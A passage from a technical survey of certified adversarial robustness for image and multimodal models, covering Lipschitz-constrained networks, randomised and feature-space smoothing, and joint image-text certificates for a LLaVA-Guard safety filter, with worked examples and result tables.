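Leino, Wang and Fredrikson took another approach in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), usually shortened to GloRo. Their network has an extra class that means "not certified". If class j has the highest score, the score of the extra class is

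max over i ≠ j of (Fᵢ + ε·Lᵢⱼ),

where Lᵢⱼ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores of classes i and j. The extra class wins whenever some rival might catch up within a distance of ε. Suppose the two highest scores are 3.0 and 2.7, ε is 36/255 and Lᵢⱼ is 1.4. The rival contributes 2.9 to the maximum, so it does not prevent certification. If Lᵢⱼ were 3, it would contribute 3.12 and the network would reject the input.

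The training labels never include the extra class, so the network must learn to score the correct class above it. It can do this by increasing the margin or by reducing Lᵢⱼ, so GloRo does not need orthogonal weights. The loss penalises a loose bound as much as a sensitive network, which encourages a tight bound.

### Linear residual blocks

Residual connections make deep networks easier to train, but their 1 + L bound compounds with depth, which makes GloRo training harder.

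LiResNet, which Hu, Zou and colleagues presented in *Scaling in Depth* (2023), avoids this by making the residual block linear and applying the activation function after the sum. The block computes x + Wx = (I + W)x, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of I + W. If W = −0.5·I, this norm is 0.5, while the usual rule gives 1.5. The training program estimates each norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most.

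This makes the bound exact within each linear block, but the bound can still be loose across blocks because the directions that successive blocks stretch most may not align. LiResNet's loss therefore includes the product of the blocks' constants.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*LipNeXt* collects results for many of these networks. On CIFAR-10, without extra training data, the accuracies in per cent are:

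| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
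| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |

No network is best at every radius. AOL has the lowest accuracy on unaltered images and the highest at 108/255, where SLL also beats both versions of LipNeXt. A loss that requires larger margins can produce this pattern with any of these layers, so the table compares whole training recipes rather than types of layer.

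Generated training images reduce the differences between layer types. When similar-sized networks with seven kinds of layer were trained with extra images from a diffusion model, their certified accuracies at 36/255 were all between 76.4% and 78.3%. The Cayley network reached 77.7%, compared with 61.4% for the smaller Cayley network in the table. The type of layer seems to matter less than network size, the loss and the data.

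Adding generated images to the training data helps most at larger radii. For the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, it raised certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters improved its accuracy on unaltered images but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255, a drop the paper attributes to overfitting. With them, a 512-million-parameter version reached 92.7% on unaltered images and 81.7% at 36/255. The certificates do not depend on where the training images came from.

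ImageNet is much harder, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The results in per cent are:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered / certified, model for ε = 36/255 | Unaltered / certified, model for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
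| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The two LipNeXt columns describe separately trained models, so no single network has both 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Training for the larger radius lowered the 2-billion-parameter network's accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points.

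LipNeXt's advantage is clearest at a radius of 1, where it exceeds LiResNet by about 8 points. At 36/255, it is only half a point ahead of BRONet with generated images, although it has about 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet without generated images, so adding them might improve it further.

Width helped more than depth. In tests on 400 of the classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

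### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Attacking the same model shows how much of the remaining gap could come from the certificate. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for a network trained with interval bound propagation, which adjusts an ordinary network so that interval bounds on its outputs stay narrow. On MNIST, the network classified 97.88% of unaltered images correctly. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, its accuracy was 93.22% under a 100-step attack, and its certified accuracy was 91.79%. Its true robust accuracy lies between those last two figures, so the certificates miss robust predictions on at most 1.43% of images.

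This is a different kind of network on an easy dataset, and the narrow gap may not carry over to 1-Lipschitz networks on photographs. *LipNeXt* reports no accuracy under attack, so the only upper limit on robust accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images. For the ImageNet model trained for 36/255, true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 41.2% and 57.0%.

### Training directly against the product bound

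The success of GloRo suggests we could use ordinary weight matrices and lower the product bound through training. Kuang and colleagues tested this in 2026. They added the product bound to the loss as a penalty, and every 200 steps they multiplied the penalty's coefficient by the ratio of the current bound to the target.

They also replaced ReLU with pairs of cosines and sines. Each layer sends x to (cos x, sin x) and then applies a weight matrix. The slopes of the pair are −sin x and cos x, whose squares add up to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small change and has no dead neurons. It also removes the problem of hidden biases, because

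sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x.

A bias therefore becomes part of the weights. If two sine neurons cancel because their biases differ by half a turn, their combined weights are zero, and the product bound accounts for the cancellation.

They trained networks of width 100 on MNIST under ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100, and compared them with four specialised layers, Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL. The cosine–sine network had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. An ordinary ReLU network trained with the same penalty also beat all four at the three loosest limits, so part of the gain comes from the penalty rather than the new activation.

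The differences in loss correspond to small differences in certified radius. At a limit of 100, the cosine–sine network's loss was 2.5 times lower than Sandwich's. For an image with one close rival class, those losses correspond to margins of about 18.6 and 17.7, which would certify radii of 0.13 and 0.125. At a limit of 10, CPL's loss corresponds to a margin of only 8.1 but a radius of about 0.57. The specialised layer therefore did better under the limits that allow larger certificates.

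Kuang and colleagues report test accuracies between 98.05% and 98.79% for all their networks, but no certified accuracy. Their experiment shows that the product bound need not be loose if training penalises it, at least in small networks, but leaves open whether the method would beat LipNeXt or BRONet on photographs.

A second experiment, closer to a pipeline, trained autoencoders on MNIST with the Lipschitz constant of the encoder and decoder together limited to 1. With a 32-dimensional embedding, the cosine–sine autoencoder's mean squared error on the training images was 23% lower than that of principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method. None of the autoencoders built from specialised layers did noticeably better than PCA.

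However, the limit of 1 applies in a norm where the size of an image x is the length of U⁻¹x, for a matrix U that the autoencoder learns during training. In the ordinary ℓ2 norm, the constant is only guaranteed not to exceed U's condition number. An ℓ2 certificate for a pipeline that contains this autoencoder would have to include that factor.

### A tight constant does not guarantee a tight certificate

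Even if a network's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 and the product bound equals it, the certified radius can be much smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier with d inputs computes the score max(x₁, …, x_d) and predicts the class from the score's sign. The score's Lipschitz constant is 1, so at the point where every input equals 0.1, the certified radius is 0.1. But an attacker has to lower every input to zero to change the decision, which takes a distance of 0.1·√d. The certified radius is about 29% smaller than that distance for two inputs, and would be about 1/55 of it for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

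A loose certificate can be made exact by changing the score while keeping the same decision boundary. Let the new score be the distance from the input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, since moving an input by a distance t cannot change its distance to the boundary by more than t. Leino (2023) uses this idea in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* to prove that, for every decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce and every radius ε, some Lipschitz function has the same boundary and certifies every input that is robust at that radius.

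Networks built from linear layers and ReLU, sorting or absolute values are piecewise linear, so they generally cannot represent such a function exactly. The points at a distance of 0.1 from a corner form an arc, but the points where a piecewise-linear network has a given score form straight segments. The certified region must therefore differ from the truly robust one, even if we know the Lipschitz constant exactly.

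Leino calculates how this error grows with dimension. Near a corner where d perpendicular boundaries meet, the simple score above fails to certify a cube of side ε. In two dimensions, 79% of the cube's points are within ε of the boundary. In ten dimensions, only about 0.25% are, so almost all the points the score fails to certify there are robust.

A network with more neurons can approximate the arc with many short segments. For a two-dimensional dataset around one corner, a network with two hidden neurons can represent an ideal boundary, but Leino needed 200 neurons to certify nearly all the points. Training also rounds the scores only near training images, so a test image near another corner may be robust without being certifiable. It is unclear how often such corners matter for photographs.

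Leino recommends smooth activation functions that preserve gradient length. Kuang and colleagues' cosine–sine pair has both properties, but nobody has yet shown that it brings certificates closer to the true distance.

Signed distance classifiers are a more direct way to get an exact certificate, because their score is trained to have a gradient of length 1. Brau and colleagues explain that if a smooth score has such a gradient in a region around the boundary, it equals the signed distance near the boundary, so the certificate there is the size of the smallest successful attack. A smooth score cannot equal the signed distance everywhere. Between two parallel boundaries, for example, the distance rises to a peak halfway and then falls, so its slope jumps there.

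### Limits in the ℓ∞ norm

Orthogonal matrices preserve ℓ2 distances but not ℓ∞ distances, so ℓ∞ certificates need different networks. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ if the absolute values of the weights into each neuron sum to at most 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that this constraint makes even simple logical functions hard to certify.

One function that is hard to certify with norm-limited layers returns 1 if at least one of its d inputs is 1, and 0 if they are all 0. A norm-limited neuron with equal weights can give each input a weight of only 1/d, so turning on a single input changes its value by 1/d. Zhang and colleagues show that, for some dataset labelled with this function, no network of any depth built from norm-limited linear layers and activations applied to each neuron separately can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 1/(2d) on all the examples. For 784 inputs, that limit is about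 0.0006, whereas a 1-Lipschitz nearest-neighbour classifier certifies 0.5.

They also prove that these networks cannot approximate the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 with a worst-case error below 1/2 − 1/(2d). Always returning 1/2 has a worst-case error of 1/2, so when d is large, these networks are hardly better than a constant, however large they are. The theorem also covers networks that use the absolute value as their activation function, so preserving the length of gradients does not remove the limit.

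Sorting activations work, but those that sort in pairs, such as MaxMin, need many layers. A MaxMin network must have more than log₂ d layers to approximate the maximum of d inputs, which means at least 11 for 784 inputs. Earlier MaxMin networks for ℓ∞ robustness had at most four. Some logical functions need a number of layers proportional to d.

Another solution is a neuron that computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned vector. Two layers of these neurons can represent any logical function. Zhang and colleagues' SortNet generalises both designs by sorting all of a neuron's inputs and taking a weighted sum. During training, it avoids sorting by randomly dropping inputs and taking the maximum of the rest. On average, this maximum equals the weighted sum if the weights fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 93.40% on MNIST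 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### A certified encoder inside a comparison system

A 1-Lipschitz network can also serve as the encoder of a larger system. In 2023, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues built LipSim, an image similarity measure, around such an encoder. They trained the encoder to imitate the embeddings of DreamSim, a similarity measure whose own encoders have no useful Lipschitz bound. One of LipSim's tasks is to decide which of two candidate images is more similar to a reference image.

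The system compares inner products of embeddings whose length is at most 1, so the certificate works as it does for an image matched with one of two texts. With a 1-Lipschitz encoder, moving the reference image by δ changes the difference between the two similarities by at most δ times the distance between the candidates' embeddings. If the similarities are 0.90 and 0.80 and the candidates' embeddings are 0.8 apart, the decision has a certified radius of (0.90 − 0.80)/0.8 = 0.125 for changes to the reference image.

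If an attacker can change all three images, each candidate can shift the difference by up to the distance it moves, δ₁ or δ₂. The decision is safe as long as 0.8δ + δ₁ + δ₂ stays below 0.1. If all three images move equally far, the radius drops to about 0.036.

The certificate applies only to LipSim, because imitating DreamSim does not give DreamSim itself a Lipschitz bound. Developers could imitate the image encoder of a model like CLIP in the same way, though the new encoder might be less accurate. *LipNeXt* leaves training on large collections of image–text pairs to future work.

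## How are multimodal systems certified today?

Most multimodal systems rely on pre-trained transformers, whose attention layers have no useful Lipschitz bound. Researchers therefore certify these systems mainly with randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and averages the results. The average has a known Lipschitz property for any model, so the model itself doesn't need a bound.

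### Why a smoothed score is Lipschitz

Let h(x) be 1 if a classifier labels the image x as a cat and 0 otherwise. This function jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The smoothed score g(x) is the average of h(x + n), where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. This average is the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy of x as a cat. It changes gradually with x because nearby images have almost the same distribution of noisy copies.

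Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, extend a 2019 proof by Salman and co-workers that makes this precise. The slope of g in a direction u of length 1 is

(1/σ²) · E[h(x + n) · (n·u)],

where E is the average over the noise. Suppose g(x) = p. The slope is then largest if h is 1 for exactly the share p of the noise that points farthest along u, and 0 for the rest. Its value in that case is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function Φ.

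This limit is about 0.4/σ at p = 1/2 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which exactly cancels the limit's dependence on p. The transformed score Φ⁻¹(g(x)) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in the ℓ2 norm. The proof only requires h to lie between 0 and 1.

The certified radius follows in one step. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the next. An input change of length δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most δ/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most δ/σ, so the winner stays ahead as long as δ is below

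R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this radius in 2019, and *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) uses it in the same form. The formula resembles the margin theorem with L = 1/σ, but it divides by 2 instead of √2 because it bounds the two scores separately. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, this is about 1.16.

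Without the inverse normal transform, the radius would be much smaller. The raw score can fall by at most 0.4/σ per unit of distance, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.5 could take a distance of only 0.61. The transformed radius can't be improved using p_A alone, because it is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. If an image lies a distance t from a flat boundary, then p_A = Φ(t/σ) and the radius is t.

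### The price of smoothing

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the certification program draws noisy copies, counts the votes and calculates a lower confidence bound. If all 10,000 copies receive the same label, p_A is at least 0.99954 with 99% confidence. The certified radius is then at most 3.31σ, however robust the model is. Using ten times as many copies would raise this limit to only 3.91σ.

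The guarantee is probabilistic. At 99% confidence, an unlucky draw may give up to one input in a hundred a radius that is too large. Certification also takes more computation than a Lipschitz certificate. Zeng and colleagues note that it usually requires more than 100,000 noisy copies per image, whereas a Lipschitz certificate requires one run of the network.

The certificate also covers only the smoothed system. If a developer certifies the majority vote but deploys the original classifier on single images, the certificate does not apply to that classifier. More noise increases the certified radius for a given p_A but also hides details that the classifier needs.

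A method that Carlini and co-workers published in 2023 reduces this last problem by using a denoising network to clean each noisy copy before classification. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as one function h, so neither needs a Lipschitz bound. Developers can therefore smooth a pre-trained classifier without retraining it on noisy images.

### Noise at the input or inside the pipeline

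The same argument applies when h is a whole pipeline. If we add noise to the original image and take a majority vote over the pipeline's final labels, the radius depends only on σ and the vote. The pipeline may contain unbounded attention, tokenisation or an argmax, all of which break a product bound. However, every noisy copy must pass through every stage.

Adding the noise at a later stage saves computation. Zeng and colleagues split a classifier into an encoder and a second part, run the encoder once, and add noise only to the embedding. If the second part has a certified radius R in the embedding space and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius for the image is R/L.

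Any looseness in the encoder's bound then shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. In the earlier invented pipeline, the encoder and generator have constants of 4 and 6. Suppose smoothing gives the classifier a radius of 1.16 around the generated image. Dividing by 24 gives a radius of 0.048 at the pipeline's input. If the bounds used for the encoder and generator were each 40 times larger than these constants, the radius would be only 0.00003.

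Zeng and colleagues avoid this by building the encoder from orthogonal convolutions and sorting activations, so that L is 1. On CIFAR-10, the time to certify an image fell from about 12 seconds to 8. They report a 5.9% loss in performance at σ = 0.25 and a 1.5% loss at σ = 1. The encoder can shrink some distances, although they describe it as preserving all of them. Sorting can map different inputs to the same output, and the residual connections average a block's input with its output, which may cancel each other. The certificate remains valid because it only requires that distances do not grow.

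### Smoothing an encoder

A majority vote certifies a label, but many multimodal systems pass an encoder's embedding to a language model or compare it with texts. Feature-Space Smoothing gives a guarantee for the embedding. It averages the encoder's embeddings over noisy copies of the image and bounds how far an attack can turn this average away from the clean image's embedding.

Let f be an encoder whose outputs have length 1, and let z = f(x) be the embedding of the clean image. Xia and colleagues turn the cosine similarity with z into a score between 0 and 1:

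S(x′) = ½ · (1 + f(x′)·z).

The vector z stays fixed while x′ varies, so S is an ordinary bounded function and the smoothing argument applies to it. Let s be the average of S over noisy copies of x. After an attack of length at most ε, the corresponding average is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ). Converting back to a cosine gives

cos(attacked smoothed embedding, z) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ) − 1.

The last step divides an inner product by the length of the smoothed embedding. This embedding is an average of unit vectors, so its length is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot decrease a positive inner product. The theorem therefore requires Φ⁻¹(s) > ε/σ, which keeps the bound positive.

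Suppose the noisy copies have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 with the clean embedding. Then s = 0.95. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed embedding keeps a cosine of at least 0.5 for every image change up to

0.5 · (Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)) ≈ 0.49.

The bound is probably pessimistic, because its worst case is an encoder that maps each noisy copy to either z or −z.

Xia and colleagues tested three pre-trained image encoders, CLIP ViT-L/14, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. They kept the encoders fixed and trained two additional parts, a denoiser with about 10 million parameters before the encoder and a small network that corrects the embedding after it. The table gives the average ℓ2 radius within which the cosine stays above 0.5, for σ = 0.5:

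| Encoder | Smoothing alone | With the two added parts | Share of images certified at 0.5, with the added parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% |

The added parts account for most of the radius. They were trained on 50 ImageNet classes and tested on new images from the same classes, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of images.

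These radii are also estimates. Xia and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies per image, but they describe a confidence bound only for the ordinary smoothing method they compare against. A 99% bound from Hoeffding's inequality would subtract about 0.015 from s and reduce the radius in the example from 0.49 to 0.42.

### What a downstream head must satisfy

A perturbed embedding can have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the clean embedding and still produce a different prediction. If the clean embedding has a similarity of 0.30 with a text, the perturbed embedding's similarity with that text can be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.98. A guarantee on the embedding becomes a guarantee on the prediction only if we know how far the embedding can turn before the prediction changes.

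For a head that picks the text with the highest cosine similarity, Xia and colleagues calculate this exactly. Let a₁ and a₂ be the image's similarities with the best text and a rival, and let ρ be the similarity between the two texts. The decision between them holds as long as the embedding keeps a cosine with z above

γ = √(1 − (a₁ − a₂)²/(2(1 − ρ))).

In the earlier CLIP-style example, the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, and the texts have a similarity of 0.8. This gives a γ of about 0.997, so a turn of 4.5 degrees can change the decision. A certificate requires s to exceed (1 + γ)/2, or about 0.998. For the encoder with an average cosine of 0.9 under noise, s is only 0.95, so this decision has no certificate, even though the features have a radius of 0.49. A confidence correction of 0.015 would rule out a certificate for any encoder in this example, though sharper statistical bounds would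 need a smaller correction.

Matching photographs with captions presents the same difficulty. Xia and colleagues tested this on the MS COCO dataset without training a new head. With σ = 0.25, SigLIP 2 found a correct caption for 67.7% of the unaltered images. Its certified accuracy was 60.1% at radius 0, 27.3% at 0.125 and 16.0% at 0.5. Many captions describe similar scenes, so the best caption often scores only slightly higher than the next.

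Classification with a trained head gave larger radii. For the same 50 ImageNet classes, Xia and colleagues trained a layer that turns the embedding into a new vector of length 1 and compares it with one learned vector per class. With σ = 0.5, the certified accuracies in per cent were:

| Encoder | Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | feature smoothing | 79.0 | 72.6 | 50.0 | 0.82 |
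| CLIP | majority vote | 79.0 | 73.3 | 53.0 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | feature smoothing | 85.6 | 81.3 | 64.0 | 1.14 |
| SigLIP 2 | majority vote | 86.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 1.23 |
| EVA-CLIP | feature smoothing | 76.3 | 71.3 | 57.3 | 0.91 |
| EVA-CLIP | majority vote | 76.6 | 71.0 | 54.5 | 0.83 |

Xia and colleagues attribute the larger radii to the classes' wide margins, which let an embedding move a long way without crossing a boundary, but this can't be the whole explanation. γ is at least 0 however wide the margin, so a prediction's radius can exceed the radius for a cosine of 0.5 by at most 0.34 at this noise level. For SigLIP 2, that would give about 0.85 instead of 1.14. The noise probably also disturbs the new layer's output less than the original embedding, which would raise s.

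The theory does not cover a language model that reads the embedding and writes text. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, Xia and colleagues measured accuracy with and without attacks but did not certify the model's answers. On a captioning task, smoothing left accuracy at 92% on unaltered images and raised accuracy under the strongest of three attacks from 1% to 65%. They used only eight noisy copies of each image, which added 0.36 seconds per image. The attacks could change every pixel value by up to 16/255. On a 224 by 224 colour image, such a change can have an ℓ2 length of 24, far larger than any certified radius in their tables.

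### Why separate image and text certificates do not join

An attacker may change both the image and the text given to a multimodal system. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) study filters for harmful content, including pairs of an innocuous image and an innocuous text that are hateful only in combination. They certify that such a filter keeps flagging the pair as unsafe.

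Delattre and colleagues explain in their conference slides that an image or text certificate assumes the other input stays fixed. The two certificates may also describe different systems, because one model adds noise only to images and the other only to text. Adding noise to both inputs removes this mismatch, but the two radii still do not form a joint guarantee.

The paper's counterexample needs a correction. It uses likelihood ratios, each of which is the probability of a noisy text after an attack divided by its probability before the attack. These ratios must average 1 over the original noise, but the paper gives values of 1 and a number much greater than 1, so the average would exceed 1 if both texts can occur. The following example makes the same point with consistent numbers.

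Suppose the noise turns the original prompt into text a or text b, each with probability 1/2. An attack on the prompt changes these probabilities to 1/4 and 3/4, so the ratios of new to old probability are 0.5 and 1.5. The image noise has σ = 1, and the system flags a pair if the filter labels more than half of its noisy copies unsafe. Let v be the component of the image noise in the direction of the attack. The filter labels a copy unsafe if v is below 1.74 with text a, or below 0.36 with text b.

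| Input | Noisy copies called unsafe |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Text attacked | 72% |
| Image moved by 0.8 | 58% |
| Both | 45% |

For any filter that classifies 80% of the original copies as unsafe, the image certificate guarantees the same decision for image changes of up to 0.84, and the text certificate guarantees that the filter still classifies at least 70% as unsafe after this text attack. Both certificates are correct, but attacking the image and text together changes the decision.

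We can still combine the underlying probability bounds. The smoothed score stays at or above 0.70 under the text attack, and the image argument applies to any fixed prompt, attacked or not. Applying that argument with a score of 0.70 gives an image radius of Φ⁻¹(0.70), or 0.52, which holds even under the text attack. A joint certificate therefore doesn't require a joint analysis, but in this example a joint analysis increases the radius to about 0.66.

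### The joint theorem

The theorem by Delattre and colleagues identifies the worst filter consistent with the observed smoothed score. It relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result on the best way to distinguish two distributions, in this case the noisy copies of the original pair and those of the attacked pair. The worst filter outputs "unsafe" mainly for copies that become rarer after the attack, so its smoothed score falls as far as possible.

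Let p(z) and p′(z) be the probabilities of the noisy text z before and after the attack, and let r be the length of the image change. For each text, the worst filter says "unsafe" if the image noise along the attack, divided by σ, is below

c(z) = k − (σ/r) · log(p′(z)/p(z)).

The number k is the same for all texts. We choose it so that the filter has the observed score p_A on the original pair:

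Σ p(z) · Φ(c(z)) = p_A.

The lowest possible score after the attack is then

Σ p′(z) · Φ(c(z) − r/σ).

The pair is safe against this attack if the second sum exceeds the decision threshold. The cut-off c(z) depends on the text, so separate thresholds for image and text cannot describe the worst case.

Image noise also simplifies the text calculation. With text noise alone, many outcomes have the same likelihood ratio, and the worst filter may have to flag only a fraction of them, such as 60% of the copies with text b. Gaussian noise breaks these ties, so there is always exactly one k, which a program can find by repeatedly halving an interval. The theorem also shows that the score never rises as r increases, so checking the largest permitted image change is enough.

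The text attacks in the main experiment append up to d tokens to the prompt. The smoothing method replaces each token in this appended region with a random one at a rate β, 25% by default. The bound depends only on how many tokens the attacker appends, so one calculation covers every suffix of the same length. Masking tokens at the same rate would work poorly, because it would hide all of a three-token attack in only 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the copies, and the worst-case score could not exceed that percentage.

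### Results for a safety filter

Delattre and colleagues tested LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels an image and text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. From the Hateful Memes dataset, they selected 400 pairs that the model calls unsafe together but whose image and text it calls safe separately. A denoiser cleaned the noisy images. They report these average certified budgets:

| Noise added to | Image radius (ℓ2) | Appended tokens |
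|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The two numbers in the last row describe different guarantees. The radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker appends a single token. At the largest text budget certified for each example, the average image radius is 3.21. The paper does not give the pixel scale. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 3.76 to a 224-by-224 colour image averages about 0.01 per value.

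The averages also come from 100 of the 400 pairs, chosen because the text or joint method could certify them. If the other 300 have no joint certificate, as this selection rule implies, the averages over all 400 would be about 0.94 for the image and 0.77 tokens for the text.

The decision threshold matters even more. The smoothed filter does not take a majority vote, but flags a pair if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are unsafe, or about one in 21,700. For image noise alone, the radius at a threshold τ is

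σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

Lowering τ from 50% to 0.0046% adds 3.91σ to every radius. With σ = 1, probably the table's setting, a pair that the model flags in exactly half of its noisy copies has a radius of 3.91 instead of 0.

Such a low threshold can make sense for a safety filter, where missing a harmful pair may be worse than a false alarm. But it also makes the filter hard to run. If an attack pushes the score down to the threshold, the filter would miss the pair about 63% of the time, because none of 10,000 noisy copies would get an unsafe verdict. Delattre and colleagues checked that image noise alone does not cause unsafe verdicts, but they do not report how often the complete filter would flag harmless pairs.

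They also attacked the smoothed filter within its certified budgets. As they interpret the results, the attack raised the share of "safe" verdicts among the noisy copies to about 74%. This is consistent with the certificate, which requires only a tiny share of "unsafe" verdicts, but a majority vote would have let these pairs through.

The filter is much weaker if the attacker can replace any token in the prompt instead of only appending tokens. The average text budget is then 1.02 tokens with text noise alone and 0.33 with both text and image noise. Replacing a single word can change the verdict on one meme, whose text reads "Look how many people love you". Random replacement also damages the prompt. With no image noise, a replacement rate of 25% across the whole text reduced accuracy from 100% to 32%, while accuracy was 95% when the noise affected only the appended region.

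Delattre and colleagues repeated the main test on MM-SafetyBench, a broader collection of 1,680 examples. Only 7.5% had an image and text that were unsafe together but not separately. For these, the average certified budgets were 3.37 for the image and 3.62 tokens for the text, so the method is not limited to the memes. The calculation took about 500 seconds per pair on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone. Almost all of this time was spent running LLaVA-Guard.

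### Certificates for changed parts

MMCert, a 2024 method by Wang and co-workers, uses a different threat model. As Delattre and colleagues describe it, the attacker may add, delete or alter by any amount a limited number of basic elements in each modality, such as image patches, text tokens or video frames. The defence repeatedly keeps a random subset of elements from each modality, classifies what remains and combines the predictions. Many of these subsets contain none of the few altered elements, so the attack can influence only some of the predictions.

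Delattre and colleagues applied this kind of subsampling to about 100 of the memes and certified none of them. LLaVA-Guard classified only 12% of the samples as unsafe on average when half of the patches and tokens were kept, and 1.8% when 5% were kept. A hateful combination may depend on two particular words and one part of the image, and keeping half of each modality preserves all three only about one-eighth of the time.

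The comparison with their own method is not like for like. They report that no example exceeded the certification threshold of 0.0046%, yet the average was 12%, so the subsampling test must have used a higher threshold, perhaps one half.

A result close to zero is still plausible at the lower threshold. If the method keeps half of the tokens, an altered token appears in half of the samples. In the worst case, those samples include all of the 12% that the model classified as unsafe, so altering that token could reduce the score to zero. At every rate tested, the average share of samples classified as unsafe was smaller than the share of elements kept, so the same worst case rules out a certificate for an example with the average score. Subsampling should do better when many parts of the input independently support the same decision, as in a long video of a single activity.

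### Semantic changes in a vision–language model

Yang and colleagues certify robustness to movement along a path in embedding space, as in the earlier gyoza picture example, rather than to changes in pixels or tokens. Two text prompts define the path. Their embeddings span a plane, and the method rotates the part of the image embedding that lies in this plane and leaves the rest unchanged.

If φ is the angle of rotation, the difference between the scores of any two classes has the form

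A·cos φ + B·sin φ + C.

The embeddings determine the three numbers. Solving for the angles where the difference is zero gives every point at which the label can change. The certificate therefore needs neither noise nor a bound on the image encoder.

A real change to the image may not move the embedding exactly along this path, so Yang and colleagues allow the true embedding to lie within a distance δ of it. A decision between two classes still holds wherever its margin exceeds δ times the distance between the two classes' text embeddings. In the earlier example with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the margin is 0.05 and the text embeddings are 0.63 apart, so the decision holds for δ up to 0.079.

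Yang and colleagues define δ so that it also covers the distance between an image embedding and its matching text embedding. For a similarity of 0.30, that distance is √(2 − 2 · 0.30), or 1.18, about 15 times what the decision tolerates. They acknowledge that the bound becomes conservative when image and text embeddings are far apart. In their tests, they chose values of δ instead of measuring the real error.

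They also compared the text-defined paths with sequences of images that gradually show the intended change. For each path, they measured the share over which the predicted label stayed the same. For generated pictures of pets whose texture changes, the text-defined path's share differed from the image sequence's by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 18.1 points for ExactLine, an earlier method that follows a straight line between two images. For aircraft backgrounds, ExactLine was closer, with a difference of 13.0 points against 14.9 for the text-defined path. The sequences of real photographs are weaker evidence because the vision–language model itself ranked the photographs by their similarity to the prompt.

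### Lipschitz bounds or smoothing

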